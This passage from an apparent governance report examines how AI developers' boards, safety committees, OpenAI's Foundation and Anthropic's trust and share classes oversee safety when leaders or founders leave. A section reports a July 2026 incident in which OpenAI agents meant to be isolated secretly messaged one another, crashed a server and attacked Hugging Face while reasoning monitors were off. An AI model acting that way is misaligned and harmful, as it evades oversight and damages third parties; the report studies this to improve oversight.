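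A loss of safety capacity can look like an improvement in safety. Suppose safety staff recorded eleven objections during the four releases before their leader resigned and none during the next two. The models may have improved, or the staff may have become too busy to look for problems or too worried about their jobs to report them, and the committee can only find out by asking.

### Questions for the month after a departure

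The committee should ask people at several levels the same questions and compare their answers. If an executive and an engineer disagree about a fact, the directors have reason to investigate.

| Question | Whom to ask | An answer that should worry the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Which release decisions are due in the next 60 days, and who will make them? | The interim holder and the head of product, separately | Each claims the same decision |
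| Who else has left the safety team or asked to move? | The personnel department | Two of the three people who understand the biology tests |
| Which tests or monitors has the company changed since the resignation? | The engineers who run them | One monitor has been off for two weeks to save computing power |
| Which recent incidents did we not hear about? | The staff who respond to incidents | Nobody keeps a list |
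| Which outside testers are waiting for access or a reply? | The testers themselves | The company stopped answering when the leader left |
| Would you have delayed the last release? | Two safety researchers, in private | They ask who will see the notes |

The committee should write down what it will do about each bad answer and by when, so that a problem reported in March, such as the missing biologists, is not left unaddressed until June.

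### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had more legal power than any safety committee is likely to get, but its dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive was still reversed. Four of the six directors dismissed him on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody seriously disputed their right to do this, because OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business.

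The directors were not ready for what followed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many also stood to lose money, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares at a very high valuation. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

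Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If so, the directors could remove their chief executive but had no reliable way of finding out what he was doing. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, disputed that safety was the cause of Altman's removal. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but because they had lost trust in Altman and not because of concerns about product safety.

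Whoever is right about the cause, the directors chose the most drastic action open to them without first winning over staff or investors. They also gave the public almost no explanation, which made it easy for employees to assume the worst. A committee with its own contacts among the staff would at least have known how employees were likely to react. A committee that can delay a release by two weeks also has an option between writing a letter of concern and dismissing the chief executive, and few employees will resign over a short delay.

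The episode may make later directors hesitate to take a similar decision, because they know that staff and investors can reverse even a lawful one. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal looks like an attempt to do so, but because it failed, it supports his argument on balance.

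### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, about two weeks after Sutskever and Leike resigned. According to OpenAI (2024), Taylor chaired it, and the other members were the directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman himself. It had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and could only make recommendations to the full board.

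Fortune (2024) presented the committee as a new team that Altman would lead, weeks after he had dismantled the old one. This exaggerated his formal role, since Taylor was the chair. It also treated the committee as a replacement for Superalignment, but directors can't do that team's research. Still, the worry was reasonable, because a chief executive who sits on the safety committee helps to judge his own launches, and a researcher who thinks he is rushing one can't tell the committee without telling him.

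Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer, while Altman was still a member. In September 2024 the committee finished its review, and OpenAI made the committee independent. Altman left the committee, and Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, as the other members. The committee gained authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on models already in use, and said that it would approve a new framework setting out what each model must achieve before launch.

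### The agreements with two attorneys general

Until October 2025, OpenAI's board could have changed all this by itself. That month the company restructured to make raising money easier, and it needed two state attorneys general not to object. They had a say because OpenAI began as a charity. In Delaware, where it is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the final outcome a substantial improvement on that plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission.

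The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the committee in the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, rather than the public benefit corporation (PBC). The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, which matters because those thresholds can be wrong or out of date. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions.

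The agreements meet some of a safety committee's needs much better than others:

| What a committee needs | What the committee has | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A written mandate | Oversight of safety in developing and releasing models, and an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions in that area | OpenAI has not published the contract that creates this right |
| Access to safety staff | A promise from 2024 of regular contact with the safety and security teams | Whether executives attend |
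| Its own advisers | The PBC must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | Whether any of them work for the committee |
| Independence | The chair can't sit on the PBC's board | In November 2025 all the other members did |
| A say over the safety lead | Nothing in the agreements | Who approves the appointment |
| Prompt notice of incidents | The chair receives whatever safety information the PBC's directors receive | There is no deadline, and no duty to tell those directors |

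The last row shows the most serious weakness. Kolter can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he gets the same papers as the directors. But if executives decide that an incident isn't worth mentioning to the directors, he won't learn about it through these rights.

The provision on resources is unusually generous. If the Foundation and the PBC disagree about which staff the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI's executives therefore can't deny advisers to the committee for long if that board insists on them. But the board may not insist, because nearly all its members also sit on the board of the PBC, which would pay for the advisers.

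The attorneys general can enforce these terms, but outsiders can't. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would "file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit". OpenAI must warn California before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, and neither party can end the memorandum alone. Senior people from the PBC must be available to meet California's office every quarter. The agreement also provides for twice-yearly meetings with members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee, but it doesn't mention meetings with the safety committee, whose chair would be the obvious person to ask about a new safety lead.

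### Two formal requests for delay

For a long time nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the committee had ever used its powers. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) asked Kolter whether it had halted a release or demanded changes, and he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath, in the trial of a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against Altman. Kolter testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" (transcript of 12 May 2026, quoted in Not For Private Gain). He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

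The testimony is the best available evidence that the committee does more than read reports. It also weakens Weissman's claim, since the nonprofit had by then made the business wait at least twice. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed before releasing them. A delay could be a three-day wait for a missing document or three months spent adding safeguards. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or only that it had never asked much of them.

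OpenAI could publish the number and length of these delays without revealing secrets. If a committee formally delayed two releases in the 18 months before its safety lead left and none in the 18 months after, outsiders would have reason to ask why.

### Staff, overlapping boards and scope

After Kolter became chair, Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. By September 2026 he had co-signed Not For Private Gain's assessment, which found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation worked on overseeing the PBC. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March, mostly to give away money, and still had no chief executive.

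The assessment also criticises Taylor, who chairs both boards. When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he replied that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of an organisation whose committee can halt any release, although he was answering a narrow question and the Foundation doesn't need its own laboratory.

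In early September, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board. Some had other ties to the business. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is another major customer. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, D'Angelo also owns shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract.

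These ties make it harder for outsiders to trust the committee when it approves a release, because outsiders can't see its reasons and have to rely on its members' judgment. The ties don't show that any director has put money before safety. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so he doesn't always side with management.

The third criticism is that the committee's scope is unclear, because OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Releasing a model surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether dissolving the Preparedness team, putting the head of safety systems under a research executive, or signing a contract with the Pentagon would. If those decisions fall outside the definition, executives can considerably reduce the company's safety capacity before the committee has any right to object. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to publish the contract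 and the board resolution that define the committee's authority, which seems a modest request.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered these criticisms point by point. An answer would fit naturally in the annual public report on progress towards its mission that the PBC promised California. The PBC had published no such report by early September 2026, and there is no clear sign of one since, though a short document on a corporate website is easy to miss. The agreement gives no date for the report and does not require it to mention the committee, so OpenAI could comply with a report that covers only its charitable grants.

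### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI dealt with one of the complaints by appointing Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board and its safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He is also an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models.

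The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to find a second Foundation director who did not sit on the PBC's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano would join both boards, which would have left the requirement unmet. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, however, he is only a non-voting observer at the PBC. Kolter also has observation rights there, so that role should not prevent Christiano from meeting the requirement.

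His appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the PBC's board. California's slightly different wording requires that "at least one current NFP director", besides the chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, in which case one of the overlapping directors should have given up a PBC seat. That reading seems strained, because the purpose was to have a second person without divided duties. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to the company, accepts that the appointment barely meets the requirement and notes that it left nine of eleven directors on both boards.

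The effect on the committee is larger. If its other members haven't changed, it now has five members, two of whom are not on the PBC's board. Those two still need a third vote for a majority. But both specialize in AI safety, so executives will find it harder to satisfy them with a reassuring summary, and each can check the other's technical judgement. Before September, if Kolter had resigned, the committee would have had no such specialist.

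According to a footnote in the announcement, Christiano will recuse himself, in his role as a government adviser, from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This prevents him from overseeing a company while testing its products for the state, but the government loses his help evaluating every developer's models. He is also another part-time director, so his arrival does not supply the missing staff.

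OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days before it announced Christiano's appointment, so he probably had no vote on the launch. Astra was hard for the committee to review because OpenAI had not yet written its safeguards for models at the Critical level. Directors can normally compare a model's safeguards with a published standard and ask about the differences, but here they had to judge whether OpenAI's new measures were sufficient while executives were still working out what would count as sufficient. Directors in that position especially need independent advisers. OpenAI could make the review more credible by publishing what the committee asked for, when it received the evidence and whether it required any changes.

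### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested what reaches OpenAI's directors, because there were several earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain has assembled the dates from OpenAI's own disclosures and press reports:

- From 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were leaving one another messages on an improvised board. Some staff noticed in May but did not understand its significance.
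- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills, and advised that stopping the test was not required.
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
- The agents attacked Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face stopped them itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED.
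- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation afterwards. When Not For Private Gain published its assessment, the public still did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier events. If nobody had, Kolter's right to see the PBC directors' papers may have made no difference, because the papers may have contained nothing about those events.

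A rule based on recognisable events would probably have alerted the committee by early July. Staff could notice that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, or that a server had crashed, without predicting an attack. The directors might still have allowed the tests to continue, but they would have had about a week to ask why the company was restarting them and whether its monitoring was switched on. OpenAI later admitted that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning had not run on these tests.

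In the week the attack began, the company's head of safety systems told staff he was leaving. Even if a committee had sent out its questions the day he resigned, most of the answers would have arrived too late. A review after a departure can find slow damage, such as a shrinking team, but catching an incident that is days away requires a reporting rule that already works.

The public learned about the committee's two delays only because a lawsuit forced Kolter to testify, and a new lawsuit could similarly show what the directors knew in June. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. The attorney general's office also said OpenAI had not answered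 its detailed questions about other incidents. OpenAI has yet to defend itself against these allegations at trial.

### The duty to monitor under Delaware law

Directors of a Delaware company can be personally liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system for learning about its most important risks, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. This principle comes from a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark.

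Shareholders rarely won these cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received worrying test results for years. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

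Blue Bell argued that it had followed federal food regulations and that managers had discussed operations with the board. The court held that neither fact showed the directors had their own system for overseeing safety. An AI developer could have the same problem if it published every document that California requires but its board never discussed whether the company's models were dangerous.

A Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that managers were not required to report safety problems to the directors, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a problem for Boeing's reputation. The judge let the main claims continue, and Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their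 insurers paid.

When an AI developer loses its safety lead, the important question is whether the board had any system for monitoring risk apart from her. If directors learned about dangerous models mainly from her monthly presentation, and nobody gives it after she leaves, the board may no longer be monitoring the risk at all. Directors who notice this and do nothing are in a much weaker legal position than directors who receive bad advice from her successor. Their minutes matter too, because the shareholders in both cases used board records to show what the directors had not discussed.

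Because OpenAI has a safety committee, a claimant would struggle to argue that the company had no system for overseeing safety. A claimant would more likely argue that directors ignored warnings, and would first have to show that the warnings reached them. This gives directors an incentive to avoid hearing bad news. Under a rule that incidents are reported to the committee automatically, directors could not choose to avoid hearing about them.

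Shareholders who sue over this duty must show that directors acted in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that they were careless or wrong. They sue on the company's behalf to recover its losses, so the duty protects people outside the company only to the extent that harming them costs the company money. In the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, harming people did cost the company money, because customers stopped buying the product. But an AI company might profit for years from a model that slightly raises the risk of a disaster.

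### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has also set up a safety and risk committee on its board. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report on KSL about Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. Neither is an Anthropic executive, so the committee avoids the problem OpenAI's had in its first months. Narasimhan's experience may be relevant because drug companies also have to decide whether uncertain test results are good enough to release a product. But neither man is an AI researcher, and the committee would have only one member if either left.

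A committee like this would need strong advisers to challenge Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer on technical points. It also has less power over releases than OpenAI's, at least under Anthropic's published policy, because the chief executive and the officer can usually finalize a Risk Report without board approval. A director who disagreed with an ordinary report would have to persuade the two executives or the rest of the board.

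Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, will sit on the nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq-listed companies normally need independent directors for that work, but Anthropic is exempt because the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls a majority of its board seats. At many companies, the nominating committee also recommends who serves on the other committees. If Anthropic's does, an executive will have a say in who oversees safety. The company could avoid this by leaving those appointments to the trust's directors.

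Google, Meta and xAI have disclosed less about what their directors do. The safety frameworks they published in 2025 mainly describe the work of managers. Google listed internal councils that review its response when a model nears a dangerous threshold. Meta relied on its own reviewers and senior leaders, and xAI planned to make a named staff member responsible for each risk. These arrangements may work well day to day, but they don't show whether anyone outside management would notice if the people running them left. In 2024 the board of Alphabet, Google's parent, opposed a shareholder proposal to add AI to the written duties of its audit committee because it considered its existing oversight sufficient.

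Some critics doubt that any of these structures matters much. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests, whatever their legal form. The two delays at OpenAI are slight evidence against this, although nobody outside the company knows what they cost. The doubt is easier to justify at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes. A director who held up one of his models could lose her seat at the next election.

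## Keeping control arrangements in force when founders leave

Founders are harder to replace than safety leads because they often hold enough votes to choose the directors. A founder may therefore have chosen the board that should manage their departure. Many employees also joined because of the founders, and outsiders judge the company's mission largely by what the founders have said and done. A new chief executive can take over the job without gaining the founder's votes or the trust of employees and outsiders.

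Anthropic has written unusually detailed rules on control of the company after founders leave, which it had to publish to sell shares to the public. They appear in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on 26 October. Prospectuses routinely warn investors that losing senior people could hurt the company, but at Anthropic enough departures would also change who elects the board.

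The main terms seem to have stayed in place until the sale. Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November kept the same structure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The final prospectus has the same split of votes, according to the summary in Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The shares began trading on 19 November, and Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* puts the company's value at roughly $1.5 trillion.

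### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of shares. Only Class A and Class N give their holders a financial stake in the company.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors |
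| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | The same general matters as Class F, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

The Class F share gives the founders a majority on ordinary questions. If shareholders have 1,000 votes in total, the Class F share carries 501 and the Class A shares together carry 499, so the founders win even if every Class A holder opposes them. Investors can't overcome this majority by buying newly issued shares, because the Class F share's votes rise in proportion to the Class A votes. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A votes to 998, the Class F share would carry 1,002.

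The real margin is wider because the founders also own Class A shares. They kept about 22% of that class after the sale, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian report on the sale. That is about 110 of the class's 499 votes, which would bring the founders to 611 and leave everyone else with 389. Astera gives the founders 51.1% of the votes, which looks like a mistake. The founders may vote their own shares however they like, so the 611 votes would not always go the same way.

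Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and any four can usually decide how to vote the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share is generally voted the way Class A holders have voted, so a split among the founders would leave the decision to investors.

The trust can remove the chief executive only through the directors it elected, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to persuade those directors to act, or replace them with others who would.

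### When one founder leaves

One founder's departure changes little formally. The trust still elects a majority of the directors, and Founder LLC still has the deciding vote on the rest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each "continuing" founder has a vote in Founder LLC, so a founder who left would presumably lose that vote but keep any Class A shares. The remaining six could then tie three to three, which seven can't do unless someone abstains.

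As more founders leave, fewer people hold power. An ordinary question needs agreement from four of seven founders, three of five, or two of three. With only three left, two people could cast a majority of the votes on general matters at one of the world's largest companies. Anthropic could prevent this by always requiring at least three founders to agree. The remaining founders would deadlock more often, but the existing rule for deadlocks would let the Class A holders decide.

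A single resignation can affect both shareholder control and safety work. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish are members of Founder LLC, and each has served as Responsible Scaling Officer. If either left while holding that post, Anthropic would lose a founder's vote and need a new officer.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities under agreements they can't revoke. If he left the company, he might keep those votes if the agreements name him personally, but a successor would inherit them, even without being a founder, if the agreements name the chief executive. A company planning for a founder's departure should settle whether such rights belong to the person or the office in every contract that names the founder.

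### When the Class F share lapses

The founders' majority begins to expire once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic takes back the Class F share 450 days later, without paying for it. Libnanews reports that other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

The whole process takes 540 days, or about 18 months. Some delay makes sense, since a founder's illness or brief absence should not change who controls the company, and the trust and investors need time to prepare. But 540 days is very long in this industry, enough for a developer that released a model every six weeks to release twelve. In its amended filing, Anthropic also warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, as Rijo reported. If the Class F share keeps its votes until the company takes it back,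 one or two remaining founders could control the share for the whole 540 days.

The rule also gives founders a reason not to resign. If three founders remain and one wants to stop working, the other two might persuade her to keep a minor job so that the share doesn't lapse. Anthropic therefore needs a strict definition of an eligible founder, such as someone who works there full-time, and somebody outside Founder LLC to apply it.

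After the share lapses, the trust still elects a majority of the directors and the Class A holders elect the others. KSL reported that the board divides into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats come up for election each year. Companies used to adopt this structure to discourage hostile takeovers.

If the board has seven seats and the trust fills four, a hostile investor could win the other three and still lose every vote on which the trust's directors agreed. The staggered terms would slow that investor down, but the trust's majority would provide most of the protection.

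### When the trust loses its Class T stock

Staggered terms matter much more if the trust loses its Class T stock. Anthropic's filing provides for that, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as quoted by KSL.

Who elected the directors would then depend on what had happened to the stock. If it had passed to another holder, that holder would presumably elect the majority of the board. If it had ceased to exist, those seats would probably go to a general shareholder vote. In that case, the founders would choose the whole board if the Class F share still existed, and the Class A holders would choose it if not. Even if the Class A holders chose the board, an investor who won every contest would normally need two annual elections to take control of a seven-seat board, because at most three seats would come up in the first. The departing directors would therefore have about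 a year to finish whatever safety work they could.

The new directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, which is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law requires them to balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. But it protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve it, and a board could easily find a respectable argument for launching a risky model.

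Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that was about 24,000 shares, which a determined charity or a few wealthy employees could afford. Someone who was harmed by a model but owns no shares could still bring an ordinary lawsuit.

The public purpose could also change. Under Delaware's usual rule, the board must propose a charter change before shareholders can vote on it. The trust's directors can therefore refuse to propose one as long as they have a majority, and the founders can vote one down as long as the Class F share lasts. If a company lost both protections, its investors and the directors they chose could remove its public purpose.

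California's SB 53 would still require Anthropic to follow its published safety framework, no matter who elected its directors, but a new board could publish a weaker framework.

### The trust's own succession

Anthropic's plan for its founders' departure relies on the trust, so the trust needs a good succession plan too. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors and executives can't pack the trust just by winning a vote. But the trustees may choose people like themselves, and nobody above them can correct a bad choice.

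Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust with five members. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. This gave Anthropic several years to see how the trust worked before the trust could elect a majority.

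Two of the first five trustees left between December 2023 and April 2024, and months later nobody had replaced them. One was Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. With three trustees left, two could have outvoted the third. Trustees may need time to find someone with the right knowledge and no financial stake in the company, but they could keep a list of candidates, as a company should for its safety lead. A rule could require them to fill a vacancy within 90 days or explain publicly why they have not.

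If the trustees' annual terms all end in the same month, a quarrel over reappointments could also leave the trust unable to act when it needs to elect a director. Three-year terms ending in different years would be safer. They would also make it harder to get rid of a trustee who missed meetings, so the other trustees would need a power of removal.

The trustees also depend on the company for much of their information. As holders of the Class T stock, they receive advance notice of some major board decisions, and Anthropic's safety policy entitles them to its Risk Reports. Both come from the executives and directors the trust is supposed to check. A trustee who wants to know whether a director has been asking good questions about safety should be able to talk to safety staff without going through management.

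### The case for Anthropic's design

Anthropic's structure is meant to let the company make expensive safety decisions without losing control to investors. If investors could elect the whole board, they might replace directors who held back a profitable model. Under the current rules, investors can hurt the company by selling their shares, but they can't choose new directors by themselves.

The design also separates control from wealth. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If they did this by giving away 80% of their Class A shares, their holding would fall from about 22% of the class to about 4%. Without the Class F share, they would lose most of their votes by donating, and might delay the donations to avoid that.

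Anthropic has also divided the founders' control among seven people and limited how long it lasts. Amodei needs three other founders to win an ordinary vote in Founder LLC, whereas Elon Musk largely controls SpaceX. At many technology companies, one founder's extra votes can last for as long as he owns enough shares, but Anthropic's founders can't keep theirs after most of them have left. This is a much better plan than relying on the last founder to choose a conscientious successor, because the trust would remain in place and would by then have several years' experience of choosing directors.

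### Can the founders overrule the trust?

A business ethics professor argued in a forum post, *What should I say publicly about accountability*, that the founders might in effect have more power than the trust after the listing. The cover of the prospectus suggests otherwise, since the Class F share has no vote on the directors the trust elects. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with the employees' support.

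That reading implies that the founders can't overrule the trust on their own, which makes the employees' Class E votes very important. Employees may be a good check, because many joined Anthropic for its mission and would see a plan to weaken the trust as a betrayal. They also know more than public investors about what the company is doing.

Most of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board in November 2023. Anthropic has in effect given its employees a formal vote in a similar conflict. If directors appointed by its trust removed Dario Amodei over a dangerous launch, employees with large shareholdings might side with him out of conviction, financial interest or both.

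Anthropic also takes Class E stock away from anyone who joins a competitor, according to contracts Rijo found filed with the prospectus. This stops a rival's staff from voting on Anthropic's affairs, but it also means that an employee who leaves for another developer because she has lost faith in the founders can't vote against them. For those who stay, a secret ballot would make their votes better reflect what they think, since few people will publicly oppose all seven founders of the company they work for.

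Even if the trust is secure, the founders' control leaves Anthropic dependent on a few people. Kaplan and McCandlish have run the safety policy, the Amodeis are siblings, and all seven founders were still at the company when it dropped its pledge to pause. Investors and staff can hope that seven friends will correct one another, but friends often make the same mistakes. The reasonable reply is that every new company depends on its founders, and that Anthropic has at least arranged for this dependence to end. That reply would be more convincing if the trust could already block a change to the safety policy, because outsiders could then see the trustees disagree with the founders while the founders are still there.

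### The trustees' expertise and the trust's terms

Mowshowitz also argued that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, so the company at least intends them to have technical knowledge.

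The trust's main job is to choose directors, and trustees don't need to understand every test to do that, because they can ask experts about a candidate. But someone has to recognise when a reassuring candidate knows too little, and the results so far are mixed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical forum post, says that at least one director the trust appointed had no visible interest in extreme risks. Neither member of the board's safety and risk committee is an AI researcher. The trust could easily deal with much of this criticism by reserving one or two of its five seats for people who have worked on AI safety and replacing them quickly when they leave.

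In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements with its October filing, so the second objection has lost much of its force. The first remains, because publication only lets people see how shareholders might overrule the trust.

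The new terms will also need monitoring. A listed company has to report changes to its charter, but the form it uses to report departing directors and officers doesn't cover a shareholder's trustees. Anthropic should promise to announce every change of trustee within a few days, as it should for changes of safety lead.

### The OpenAI Foundation's power over directors

OpenAI's control arrangements depend less on its founders' votes than Anthropic's do. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the public benefit corporation's directors and can remove them at any time. No founder is publicly known to hold a share like Anthropic's Class F, so Altman could resign without changing who has the right to choose the board. His influence in 2023 came from the support of employees and investors, which a charter cannot transfer to a successor.

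The Foundation also has more power than Anthropic's trust, which elects only a majority of the board. But this power would be awkward to use, because the two boards overlap so heavily that the Foundation's directors would mostly be removing themselves. Anthropic's trustees are a separate group, so they can replace a director without giving up a seat of their own.

A share listing would probably not end the Foundation's power by itself. Issuing new shares would reduce the Foundation's stake in the PBC, but its right to choose directors doesn't depend on the size of that stake. That right is also among the conditions on which Delaware's attorney general accepted the restructuring, and selling shares would not cancel those conditions. OpenAI could still ask to renegotiate them if bankers said investors wanted a say in electing the board.

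Anthropic's listing makes that request harder to justify. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz noted that investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, even though public shareholders can't elect a majority of Anthropic's directors or outvote its founders on the remaining seats. OpenAI would be offering investors fairly similar terms, so the attorneys general would have good reason to refuse the request.

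A listing could make the Foundation's control easier to check. Anthropic published its trust agreement with its prospectus after years of requests from critics. OpenAI would probably have to file the unpublished contract that defines the Foundation's powers over the PBC. It could publish that contract now, so that any weakness can be fixed before investors buy shares on those terms.

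## What departing staff can say and what it shows

A safety lead who has just resigned probably knows whether staff followed the company's safety rules last month, which outsiders can't learn from reading its charter and safety framework. She has seen which test results her colleagues disputed, which requests for computing power the company refused and how often executives overruled her. She also no longer needs those executives' approval for a promotion. Courts can extract such facts too, as they did from Zico Kolter, but they work slowly, whereas a safety lead can publish a paragraph on the day she leaves.

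A departing employee may have good reasons not to speak openly. Her contract almost certainly has a confidentiality clause, which forbids her to reveal the company's secrets. Some of those should stay secret, such as how a model helped a tester design a toxin. But if she says the company ignored a worrying biology result, readers can't judge whether she is right unless she describes the result, and the company can sue her if she does. A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids criticism even if it relies only on public facts.

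Money can also discourage departing staff from speaking out. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees own them only after working for a set time. A safety lead who resigns loses her unvested shares whether or not she speaks, so they mostly discourage her from leaving rather than from speaking out. She should keep her vested shares, but if the company isn't listed, she may be able to sell them only in sales the company arranges, and it could exclude her. She also needs another job, and the few companies that would pay for her experience may not want to hire a public critic.

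### OpenAI's exit agreements

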